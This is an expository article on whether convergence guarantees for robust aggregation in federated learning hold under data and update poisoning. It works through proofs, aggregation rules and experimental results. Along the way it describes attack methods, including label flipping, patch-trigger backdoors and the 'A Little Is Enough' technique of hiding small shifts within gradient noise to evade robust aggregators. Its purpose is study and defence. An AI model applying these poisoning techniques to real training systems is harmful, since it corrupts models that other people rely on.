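# Do convergence guarantees for convex, smooth losses hold for neural networks trained under poisoning in federated learning?

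## What is being trained, what is poisoned, and what does it mean to converge?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it, such as phone users or hospitals. Each participant (a client) works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that change to a central server, which combines the changes and updates the model. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check it, and a client that sends a bad update, by accident or on purpose, can damage the shared model.

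Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers written θ, by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Textbook proofs show that this reaches the lowest possible loss if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and smooth (the gradient never changes abruptly), and if every gradient is genuine. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and in federated training under attack, some gradients are not genuine.

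### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and sends it back.
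3. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and changes the parameters accordingly.

Step 2 has two versions. In FedSGD, the simpler one, each client computes a single gradient over its local data, and the server subtracts the average gradient, multiplied by a step size γ, from θ. In FedAvg, each client takes many gradient steps locally and returns the resulting parameters. If each client takes exactly one step, the two versions agree, because averaging the clients' updated parameters gives the same result as taking one step with the average gradient.

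With more local steps they differ, and for a non-convex loss the average of several good models can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small networks, each on a separate set of 600 handwritten digits. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters gave a poor model, but when both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The second result is the relevant one because clients in a federated round share a starting point, but it is one experiment on an easy dataset, not a proof.

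Most analyses of poisoning cover the one-gradient version, with every client taking part and given equal weight. Of the *n* clients, *f* are corrupted, and the server does not know which.

### Whose loss counts

With no attackers, the natural goal is to minimise the average of all *n* clients' losses. This goal makes no sense once some clients are attackers, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and client *i* has the loss ½(θ − aᵢ)², which is lowest when θ equals that client's own number aᵢ. Four honest clients hold the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth, corrupted client claims 100. The average loss over all five is lowest at θ = 20.8, and the attacker can move that minimum anywhere by claiming a different number. An algorithm that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore return whatever value the attacker chose.

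Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore take as the target the honest loss, the average over the set H of the *n* − *f* uncorrupted clients:

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

In the toy case, the honest loss is lowest at θ = 1.0. The server cannot compute this loss because the server does not know which clients are honest. Researchers use it as a measure in proofs and in experiments where they planted the attackers themselves. The honest loss also excludes any genuine data that corrupted clients hold, which could matter if one of them held the only examples of some rare kind.

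### What the attacker can do, and what for

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two threats. Under data poisoning, a corrupted client runs the training procedure correctly on falsified data, such as images of the digit 1 labeled as 7 (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*). Under update poisoning, a corrupted client may send the server any vector. The literature calls such a client Byzantine and often calls the attack model poisoning. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, because a client that can send any vector can send the gradient of falsified data. A guarantee against Byzantine clients therefore covers both.

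Farhadkhani and colleagues also allow for clients whose data is only partly falsified, where an attacker controls *b* of a client's *m* examples. The target then uses only the other *m* − *b* examples.

Attacks also differ in their aim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade a model on all inputs. A backdoor makes the model misclassify only inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the earliest example NIST cites, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a single class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Some targeted attacks use no trigger and instead change the model's predictions on a few specific inputs.

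The difference matters for proofs. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) stresses that an attack on overall accuracy has to change the model's predictions on nearly every client's data. Such an attack therefore raises the honest loss. But if no honest client holds an image with the backdoor's patch, the honest loss can be arbitrarily low while the backdoor works perfectly.

### Replacing the average

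A robust aggregation rule is a replacement for the average in step 3 that limits how far a few outlying updates can drag the result. Four rules recur throughout the literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value among the clients.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values and averages the remaining *n* − 2*f*.
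- The geometric median is the vector whose summed distance to all the clients' vectors is smallest.
- Krum outputs one of the clients' own vectors, namely the one that lies closest to its neighbours. For each vector it adds up the squared distances to the nearest others, *n* − *f* − 2 of them in the original version as *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) gives it, and it returns the vector with the smallest sum.

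In the toy case, if θ starts at 0, the clients' downhill directions are their own numbers, which are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 from the honest clients and 100 from the attacker. The plain average is 20.8. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 100 and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03. The geometric median of single numbers is the median, so it is also 1.0, as is Krum's output. The honest values average 1.0, so every robust rule comes close and the plain average is far off.

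These rules require the server to see each client's update separately, which conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes that update poisoning is even harder to counter when that protocol is in use. The trimmed mean and Krum also need a value for *f*, which the server does not know. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists as an open problem what fraction of clients it is reasonable to assume are compromised.

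### Measuring how robust a rule is

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the quality of a rule in one number, the robustness coefficient κ (kappa). Take any *n* vectors and any group S of *n* − *f* of them, and let x̄ with subscript S stand for the group's average. A rule F has coefficient κ if it always satisfies

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

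The inequality bounds the rule's squared error by κ times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. A smaller κ is better. S represents the honest clients, and the inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server cannot identify which clients are honest.

In the toy case, the honest spread is 0.005. The trimmed mean is off by 0.033, so its squared error is 0.22 times the spread. The plain average is off by 19.8, so its squared error is about 78,000 times the spread. A more extreme attack could make this ratio arbitrarily large, so the plain average has no finite κ.

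No rule can bring κ down to zero either. Suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the four are the honest ones, their spread is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. The server receives the same five numbers if the attacker sent one of the zeros and the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The rule then still outputs 0, but the honest mean is 0.25, so the squared error is a third of the honest spread. In general, the same argument shows that κ is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), and that no finite κ exists once half the clients are corrupted.

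The table gives the upper bounds on κ that Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing*, calculated for 100 clients. A rule may do better than its bound. Their Krum is a slight variant that uses the *n* − *f* nearest vectors, counting the vector itself. In the table, r is *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

| Rule | Proven κ | *f* = 1 | *f* = 10 | *f* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
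| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.06 | 6.75 | 18 |
| Best conceivable | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

With few attackers, the trimmed mean has a much smaller κ than the other three rules. Its κ shrinks along with *f*, while theirs stays above a fixed constant as soon as there is a single attacker. Suppose 500 honest clients send −1 and another 500 send +1, so that the honest average is 0. One attacker who sends +1 creates a majority for +1, so both medians and Krum output 1, while the trimmed mean moves to about 0.001. At 40 attackers in 100, the trimmed mean no longer has this advantage, and Krum has the smallest proven κ.

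The medians and Krum can fail even without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives simple convex problems on which ordinary stochastic gradient descent (which uses noisy gradients from small samples of data) converges, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum miss the optimum however many clients take part. They miss it because the gradients are skewed or clustered, so their middle value differs from their mean. The size of the error depends on how much honest clients differ. If they all send the same vector, the spread is zero and any finite κ gives the exact answer, but if they hold different kinds of data, the spread never goes away.

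### What "converges" can mean

Papers that claim convergence under attack do not all claim the same thing. From the strongest to the weakest, the claim can be that

1. the parameters approach the minimiser, the point where the honest loss is lowest;
2. the honest loss approaches its minimum, wherever the parameters may be;
3. the gradient of the honest loss becomes small at some iterate, that is, in at least one round of training;
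4. one of the above happens only up to an error floor, a positive amount below which the bound does not fall however long training runs.

For a smooth loss, each of the first three implies the next. The reverse implications do not hold in general. For example, the function (θ² − 1)² has its minimum value, 0, at both θ = 1 and θ = −1, so a loss near 0 does not determine the parameters. Neural networks also have many parameter settings with the same loss, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the model's outputs. The gradient of (θ² − 1)² is also zero at θ = 0, but that point is a local maximum with a loss of 1. A point with zero gradient is called a stationary point, and it may be a minimum, a saddle point or a maximum.

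Theorists settle for stationary points because, as *Fixing by Mixing* notes, finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is NP-hard in general (no known efficient method works in every case). The guarantee also holds only "at some iterate", so the last model of the run may not satisfy it. The server cannot tell which model does, because it never sees the honest gradient. The algorithm in *Fixing by Mixing* gets around this by returning the model from the round with the smallest aggregated update.

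Poisoning raises the error floor. When honest clients hold different data, the same messages can fit two different sets of honest clients with different best models, as in the example of the four zeros and the one. More rounds do not resolve this ambiguity. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, therefore includes the floor in its definition of success. It calls an algorithm resilient to *f* corrupted clients with error ε if the honest loss of its output is within ε of the minimum. For general non-convex losses, it instead requires the squared gradient to be at most ε. A guarantee whose floor is higher than the loss at the start of training is true but useless. For a neural network, the question is which of the first three claims still holds when *f* of the *n* clients are corrupted, and how high its error floor is.

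## Why does gradient descent converge on a convex, smooth loss, and where does poisoning enter the proof?

Poisoning affects the textbook proof for convex, smooth losses in only one place, the gradient that the server uses in each round. Below, ℒ is the honest loss, ∇ℒ is its gradient, and θ* is a minimiser of ℒ. We assume that every honest client sends the exact gradient of its own loss.

### Smooth, convex and strongly convex losses

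A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters do:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \le L\,\|\theta'-\theta\|$$

It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents. It is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if it also rises above each tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\theta'-\theta\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

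Setting μ to 0 gives the definition of plain convexity. If the loss has second derivatives, all three conditions bound its curvature. Smoothness keeps the curvature between −L and L in every direction, convexity rules out negative curvature, and strong convexity requires curvature of at least μ in every direction.

The squared error ½(θ − a)² has μ = L = 1. The logistic loss, the usual choice for simple classifiers, is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, because it flattens as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1.

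### Why a small enough step goes downhill

Smoothness limits how far the loss can bend away from its tangent. Move in a straight line from θ to θ′. A fraction *s* of the way along, the gradient differs from the gradient at θ by at most L*s*‖θ′ − θ‖. Adding up these differences along the line gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \le \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\theta'-\theta\rangle+\frac{L}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

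Now let θ′ be the result of one gradient step, θ − γ∇ℒ(θ):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \le \mathcal{L}(\theta)-\gamma\left(1-\frac{\gamma L}{2}\right)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2$$

This is the descent lemma. The bracket is positive when γ is below 2/L, so each step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at γ = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²/(2L). The proof does not use convexity.

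The two-parameter loss ½x² + 5y² shows what happens when the step size γ reaches the limit 2/L. Its curvature is 1 along x and 10 along y, so L is 10 and 2/L is 0.2. The gradient is (x, 10y), so each step multiplies x by 1 − γ and y by 1 − 10γ.

- With γ = 0.1, x shrinks by 10% per step and y reaches 0 at once.
- With γ = 0.2, y flips between two values of opposite sign forever.
- With γ = 0.21, each step multiplies y by −1.1. It overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Starting from x = y = 1, where the loss is 5.5, fifty steps raise the loss to about 69,000.

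The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the shallowest direction determines how long training takes. With γ = 0.1, reducing x by a factor of 100 takes 44 steps.

### From downhill to the minimum

A falling loss could still level off somewhere above the minimum. Convexity rules this out. The tangent at θ lies below the graph at θ*, so the gap ℒ(θ) − ℒ(θ*) is at most ⟨∇ℒ(θ), θ − θ*⟩. Combining this with the descent lemma at γ = 1/L gives, after some algebra,

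$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) \le \frac{L}{2}\left(\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\right)$$

If we add this up over T rounds, all the distances on the right cancel except the first and the last. Since the loss never rises, its final value is no worse than the average, and so

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) \le \frac{L\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2T}$$

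Strong convexity gives a much faster rate, and it applies to the parameters themselves. For any step size up to 1/L,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\| \le (1-\gamma\mu)^T\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|$$

The reason is the same as in the two-parameter example. The gradient at θ equals the average curvature between θ and θ* times the displacement θ − θ*. All curvatures lie between μ and L, so one step multiplies each component of the displacement by a number between 1 − γL and 1 − γμ, where 1 − γL ≥ 0. Making the error a hundred times smaller can take a hundred times as many rounds under the convex bound, but takes a fixed number of extra rounds under strong convexity.

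### Adding an error to every step

Now let *f* of the *n* clients send whatever they like. The server's aggregation rule then returns ∇ℒ(θ) + e, where the attacker can choose the error e afresh in each round. Suppose that the rule keeps the length of e at or below some number Δ. With a step size of at most 1/L, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \le (1-\gamma\mu)\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|+\gamma\Delta$$

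Each round shrinks the old distance and adds at most γΔ. Whenever the model is farther than Δ/μ from the minimiser, the shrinkage outweighs the addition. Over T rounds,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\| \le (1-\gamma\mu)^T\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{\Delta}{\mu}$$

The error floor Δ/μ does not depend on the step size, because a smaller step shrinks both the error that poisoning adds each round and the progress toward the minimum by the same factor.

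The attacker can reach this floor. In the earlier example with five clients, μ is 1 and the trimmed mean is off by 0.033 in every round, so the model settles at 1.033 instead of the honest optimum of 1.0. An attacker shifts the model most by pushing in the direction where the loss curves least. On ½x² + 5y², a constant gradient error of 0.1 moves the point where the model settles by 0.1 along x but only 0.01 along y.

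The size of Δ depends on the aggregation rule and on how much the honest clients' gradients differ. If the spread of these gradients never exceeds G², a rule with robustness coefficient κ has Δ = √κ · G. For the trimmed mean with 10 corrupted clients out of 100, the proven κ is 0.84, so Δ is at most 0.92G.

Repeating the descent calculation with the faulty gradient and γ = 1/L gives a second inequality, which again needs no convexity:

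$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2-\Delta^2}{2L}$$

Under strong convexity the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the gap to the lowest loss, so the gap settles at or below Δ²/(2μ), which is κG²/(2μ). Could a cleverer method remove this floor? Allouah and colleagues prove that it could not. On smooth, strongly convex losses whose honest spread can be as large as G², no algorithm can guarantee a gap below

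$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot G^2$$

With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, the floor is 0.016G²/μ, while the trimmed mean's guarantee is 0.42G²/μ. A rule with the best possible κ would come within a factor of four of the floor. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that falsified data alone can force an error of order (*f*/*n*)G²/μ, so the floor does not depend on letting the attacker send arbitrary vectors.

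### Convexity alone is not enough

As μ approaches zero, Δ/μ grows without limit, and a better proof could not avoid this. An example is the one-parameter loss that equals ½θ² for θ between −0.1 and 0.1 and continues as a straight line on each side, with slope −0.1 on the left and 0.1 on the right. This loss is convex and smooth with L = 1, and its minimum is at 0.

Suppose a loss equals ½θ² near its minimum, but its slope never exceeds 0.1. If γ is 1 and an attacker shifts the aggregated gradient by −0.2 in every round, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.4. After 1,000 rounds it is at about 100 and the loss is about 10, and both keep rising because the honest gradient is too small to cancel the attack. Under the same attack on ½θ² itself, the model moves to 0.2 and stays there, because the honest gradient grows with distance from the minimum until it cancels the attack.

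Logistic regression has this weakness, because the gradient from one example is never longer than that example's feature vector, however wrong the prediction is. A common remedy is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which makes it strongly convex with μ at least λ. But λ is usually small. With λ = 0.0001, the model is only guaranteed to end up within 10,000Δ of the minimiser, which may be useless in practice.

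Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a theorem for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and they get around the problem by stopping early. Their bound on the distance to the minimiser grows by Δ/L per round. They therefore run exactly L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/Δ rounds, in which the bound doubles, and show that the final loss is within

$$16\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|\,\Delta\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{2L}\right)$$

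of the minimum. This can be a weak promise. If the model in the straight-line example starts at θ = 10, the prescribed training lasts 50 rounds and the attack raises the loss from 0.995 to 1.495. The theorem holds, since it allows a loss of up to 35.2. In general, the bound is lower than the starting loss gap only if the gradient at the start is more than 16 times as large as Δ.

### What convexity contributes

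These proofs use convexity for three different purposes, and a non-convex loss can fail at each of them separately.

Convexity makes every stationary point a global minimum. If the gradient at θ is zero, the tangent there is flat, and a convex loss never falls below its tangent, so no point has a lower loss than θ. More generally, the earlier inequality shows that the gap between the loss at θ and the minimum loss is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the minimiser. Without convexity, the descent lemma still shows that the gradient shrinks to about Δ, but a small gradient no longer implies a low loss.

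Strong convexity also makes the effects of past errors shrink over time. An error of size Δ made *k* rounds ago now displaces the model by at most γΔ(1 − γμ)ᵏ. In the two-parameter example with step size 0.1, a displacement along x halves about every seven rounds. If the attack ends, the model returns to the honest minimiser, wherever the attacker had moved it. Under convexity alone, the effects of old errors may not shrink, and in a flat direction they add up.

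Finally, convexity keeps nearby training runs together. If two copies of a model start with slightly different parameters and train on the same convex loss with a step size of at most 2/L, the distance between them never grows, because each step multiplies each component of their difference by a number between −1 and 1. Where the loss has a negative curvature of −*c*, the multiplier is 1 + γ*c*, and the copies separate. The function (θ² − 1)² from the previous section has curvature −4 at θ = 0. With γ = 0.05, two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart by about 20% per step at first, and after 50 steps one is close to 1 and the other close to −1. A single poisoned update could cause the initial difference. Proofs that compare a clean run with a poisoned one therefore need the distance between the runs not to grow.

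### The median and trimmed mean theorems

For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove a bound of the Δ/μ form for gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. They assume that all honest data come from a single distribution, with *m* examples per client, and they aim to minimise the expected loss over it. They also assume that this loss is smooth and μ-strongly convex, that the parameters stay in a bounded region, and that γ is 1/L. With high probability, the model then ends within 2Δ/μ of the minimiser. The factor of 2 arises because they use a slightly looser shrinking factor than 1 − γμ.

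Their main contribution is the size of Δ. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \sim \frac{f}{n\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac{1}{m}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed}} \sim \frac{f}{n\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

A gradient computed from *m* examples has random noise of order 1/√*m*, and the term with *f* reflects how far attackers, who make up a fraction *f*/*n* of the clients, can shift the result without being distinguishable from that noise. The term 1/√(*nm*) is the ordinary sampling error of *nm* examples and would remain without an attack. The extra 1/*m* is the median's error on skewed gradients. The trimmed mean avoids this term, but its theorem assumes gradients with thin tails. Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on the terms the two rules share, except in constants, logarithms and the dependence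 on the number of parameters.

If honest clients have identically distributed data, both floors shrink to zero as clients collect more of it, because the honest clients' gradients become more alike. When clients hold different kinds of data, those gradients still differ, so the floors remain.

The bounds on Δ do not depend on convexity. The 2018 paper *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* makes this explicit by treating a robust rule as a "Δ-inexact gradient oracle", a source of gradients with an error of at most Δ, and restating the results for the median and trimmed mean in that form. In its bounds, the term with *f* grows with √*d* for the median and with *d* for the trimmed mean, where *d* is the number of parameters.

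The number of parameters causes a further difficulty in the median theorem, which requires

$$\frac{f}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{n-f}}+\frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt{m}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where S measures the skewness of the gradients. For a dataset of any realistic size the logarithm is above 1, so the number of honest clients has to be more than four times the number of parameters. A logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and 10 classes, has nearly 8,000 parameters and would need more than 30,000 clients. Yin and colleagues tested one with 40 clients. The median theorem does not cover that experiment, even though the loss is convex.

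Their experiments used the MNIST digit images and corrupted clients that replaced each label *y* with 9 − *y*. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clients | Corrupted | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 5% | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 10% | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

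The robust rules recover nearly all of the lost accuracy for the convex model and a good part of it for the network. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convexity, because the network was also trained with fewer clients, a larger share of them corrupted, and noisier gradients, computed from a tenth of each client's data.

The strongly convex theorem does not apply to the network. Yin and colleagues do not rely on it there, because they also prove a weaker theorem for smooth non-convex losses. They mention a mismatch between theory and experiment only for another algorithm, in which each client trains to completion and the server takes the median of the resulting models once. Their proof for that algorithm covers only quadratic losses, but they observe that it still improved accuracy with the logistic loss.

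### FLTrust and FedRecover

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples. In each round, the server computes its own update from these examples. It discards any client update that points more than 90 degrees away from its own, rescales the others to the length of its own, and averages them with more weight on those that point in a similar direction.

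Their theorem has the familiar form of a shrinking distance plus a floor, and it claims to hold for any number of corrupted clients. It assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, identically distributed data on the clients and the server, and one local step per round. However, the shrinking factor in the theorem is at least

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}+2\gamma L$$

and the proof sets γ to μ/(2L²), which makes the second term μ/L. The sum is then above 1 for every possible μ and L. If μ/L is 0.1, for example, it is 1.099. The bound therefore grows from round to round, and the condition under which the theorem promises convergence never holds. Other step sizes do not help. The cause is an early step of the proof, which allows the aggregated gradient to be wrong by twice the length of the true gradient, enough to reverse its direction.

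A tighter proof might repair this for a limited number of attackers, but no proof could hold for every number. If all clients are corrupted and send the same vector, at slightly less than a right angle to the server's gradient, FLTrust accepts it and rescales it to the gradient's length. On the loss ½‖θ‖², each step then moves the model slightly farther from the minimum.

The method nevertheless did well in tests. When 20% of clients were corrupted and used an attack designed against FLTrust, it misclassified 20% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Plain averaging misclassified 16% without an attack. But the theorem would not explain FLTrust's result even if its bound were sound, because no test task met its assumptions on both the loss and the data. Five of the six tasks trained neural networks, and the sixth used logistic regression on smartphone sensor data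 that differed from user to user. Cao and colleagues state the assumptions alongside the theorem but do not discuss whether neural networks satisfy them.

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the server has already identified the corrupted clients and needs to recover a clean model. Retraining from scratch with the remaining clients would work, but it requires a lot of computation from them. FedRecover also restarts training, but in most rounds the server estimates each client's update from the models and updates it stored during the original, poisoned run. It does this by approximating how the client's gradient changes between the old model and the new one. The clients compute exact updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks suspiciously large.

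Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays within a bounded distance of the model retraining would produce, under assumptions that include a smooth, strongly convex loss. Here Δ is the server's own estimation error, and strong convexity keeps that error from accumulating. In practice, the estimates need to be accurate. When the server used one shared curvature estimate for all clients, as an earlier detection method does, the recovered model could be little better than random guessing.

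In one MNIST test, 40 corrupted clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. Retraining and FedRecover each produced a model with a 7% error rate and cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. The theorem concerns the distance between the two models' parameters, which these error rates do not measure. The theorem also assumes that clients compute full gradients, while clients in the experiments used small random samples.

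Assuming strong convexity is odd in this setting, because if the loss were strongly convex, the server would not need to restart. It could exclude the corrupted clients and continue training from the poisoned model, and the distance to the honest minimiser would shrink by the factor 1 − γμ in every round. Restarting makes sense because a non-convex loss has no such guarantee, and further training may never undo the damage.

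## Does the guarantee survive minibatch noise, local training and client sampling?

Gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss brings the squared gradient norm of the honest loss down to about κG², where G² bounds the spread of the honest clients' gradients, if gradients are exact and every client takes one step in every round. In real federated training, clients usually estimate gradients from small random samples of their data (minibatches), take many steps before they report back, and take part in only some of the rounds. A weaker guarantee still holds under these conditions. Minibatch noise raises the error floor unless clients average it away, local training requires much smaller steps, and client sampling can make attackers a larger share of a round's participants than of all clients.

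### Small shifts that hide in the noise

If all honest clients hold the same kind of data, G is 0 and exact gradients would leave no error floor. Minibatch gradients, however, contain random noise with a variance of up to σ². This noise makes the honest updates differ, so an attacker can shift the result by a similar amount without standing out.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) bases an attack on this idea. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. They all send the same value, and they choose its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, so that a few honest clients lie even farther out. With 24 corrupted clients out of 50, the attackers need only two honest clients beyond them to control the median. If the updates follow a normal distribution, about 4% of them lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above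 the mean, so the attackers can send the value at that point. When all clients have the same kind of data, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own data alone.

A small convolutional network reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without an attack. Baruch and colleagues then had 20% of the clients shift every parameter by one standard deviation. They report that accuracy dropped by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan (which combines Krum with a trimmed mean) and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%, so plain averaging ended at about 43% accuracy and Krum at about 20%. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations, but it does not protect against attackers who send huge values.

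A shift this small matters because it repeats every round. Over 100 rounds, a constant shift of 0.2 standard deviations adds up to 20 standard deviations, while independent noise of one standard deviation per round adds up to only about 10 because much of it cancels.

The same method can hide a backdoor. With 24% of clients corrupted and a target shift of only 0.2 standard deviations, a digit classifier trained with the trimmed mean misclassified every test image that contained the attackers' patch. Its accuracy was still 95.3%, compared with 96.1% without an attack.

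### Why the server needs a memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that no rule that treats each round separately can remove this error. The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server. The example below applies this construction to 1,000 clients, of whom up to 120 may be corrupted.

In the first situation, no client is corrupted. Noise makes each client's gradient θ − 7.07 with a probability of 2%, and otherwise it is θ. The average gradient is θ − 0.14, so the honest loss is lowest at θ = 0.14. In the second situation, every honest client always sends θ, and the honest loss is lowest at θ = 0. Each round, about 20 of the 120 attackers send θ − 7.07, and the number varies as it would by chance in the first situation.

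The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases. If its method ignores who sent which number, it ends up at the same θ in both, and is at least 0.07 away from the right answer in one of them. More rounds do not help. In general, the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The proof uses strongly convex losses, so the problem doesn't come from the shape of a neural network's loss. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. It requires at least 4(1 + ln T) corrupted clients for a run of T rounds, which is 32 clients for 1,000 rounds.

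The unusual values come from different clients each time in the first situation, and always from the same 120 clients in the second. A server that tracks individual clients can use this difference. If the attackers could take over a different set of clients every round, the difference would disappear, and the lower bound would apply to every algorithm.

### How momentum shrinks the honest spread

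The remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum. In round *t*, client *i* computes a new gradient *g* and sends

$$m_{i,t} = \alpha\,g_{i,t} + (1-\alpha)\,m_{i,t-1}$$

where α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means a longer memory. Take two honest clients with the same kind of data, and let D be the expected squared distance between the vectors they send. In the first round they send plain gradients, so D is at most 2σ². After that, the old difference shrinks by the factor 1 − α and fresh noise enters with weight α. The new noise is independent of the old, so

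$$D_t \le (1-\alpha)^2 D_{t-1} + 2\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

With α = 0.1, this bound settles at one nineteenth of its starting value. Averaging does not shrink a constant shift, so a shift of one standard deviation of the honest updates becomes more than four standard deviations after averaging. An attacker must therefore use a much smaller shift to stay hidden.

Momentum introduces an error because it includes gradients from earlier rounds, when the parameters were different. Smoothness limits this error to L times the distance the model has moved since then. The proof therefore requires γ to be at most α/(8L), so a longer memory requires smaller steps. The theorem allows γ and α to both shrink like 1/√T. Over a long run, the spread of the honest updates then goes to zero, and the floor goes to zero as a result.

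For smooth non-convex losses, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)}$$

up to constants, factors that depend on L and the starting loss, and terms that shrink faster. Without attackers, doubling the number of clients halves the number of rounds needed. With a fixed fraction *f*/*n* of corrupted clients, the second term remains however many clients join.

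The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the constants in the proofs. The paper proposes a rule called centred clipping, which limits how far each client's vector can lie from the previous round's result and then averages. Its proven robustness constant is 4,000, and the proof allows at most 10% corrupted clients. With 10 corrupted clients out of 100, and L times the initial loss gap equal to σ², the full bound falls below σ² only after about 124 million rounds. The trimmed mean's proven κ of 0.84 corresponds to a constant of about 4.2 in the same theorem, which brings the bound below σ² after about 1,300 rounds. Because the theorem is the same, nearly all of the difference comes from how tight the proofs for the two rules are.

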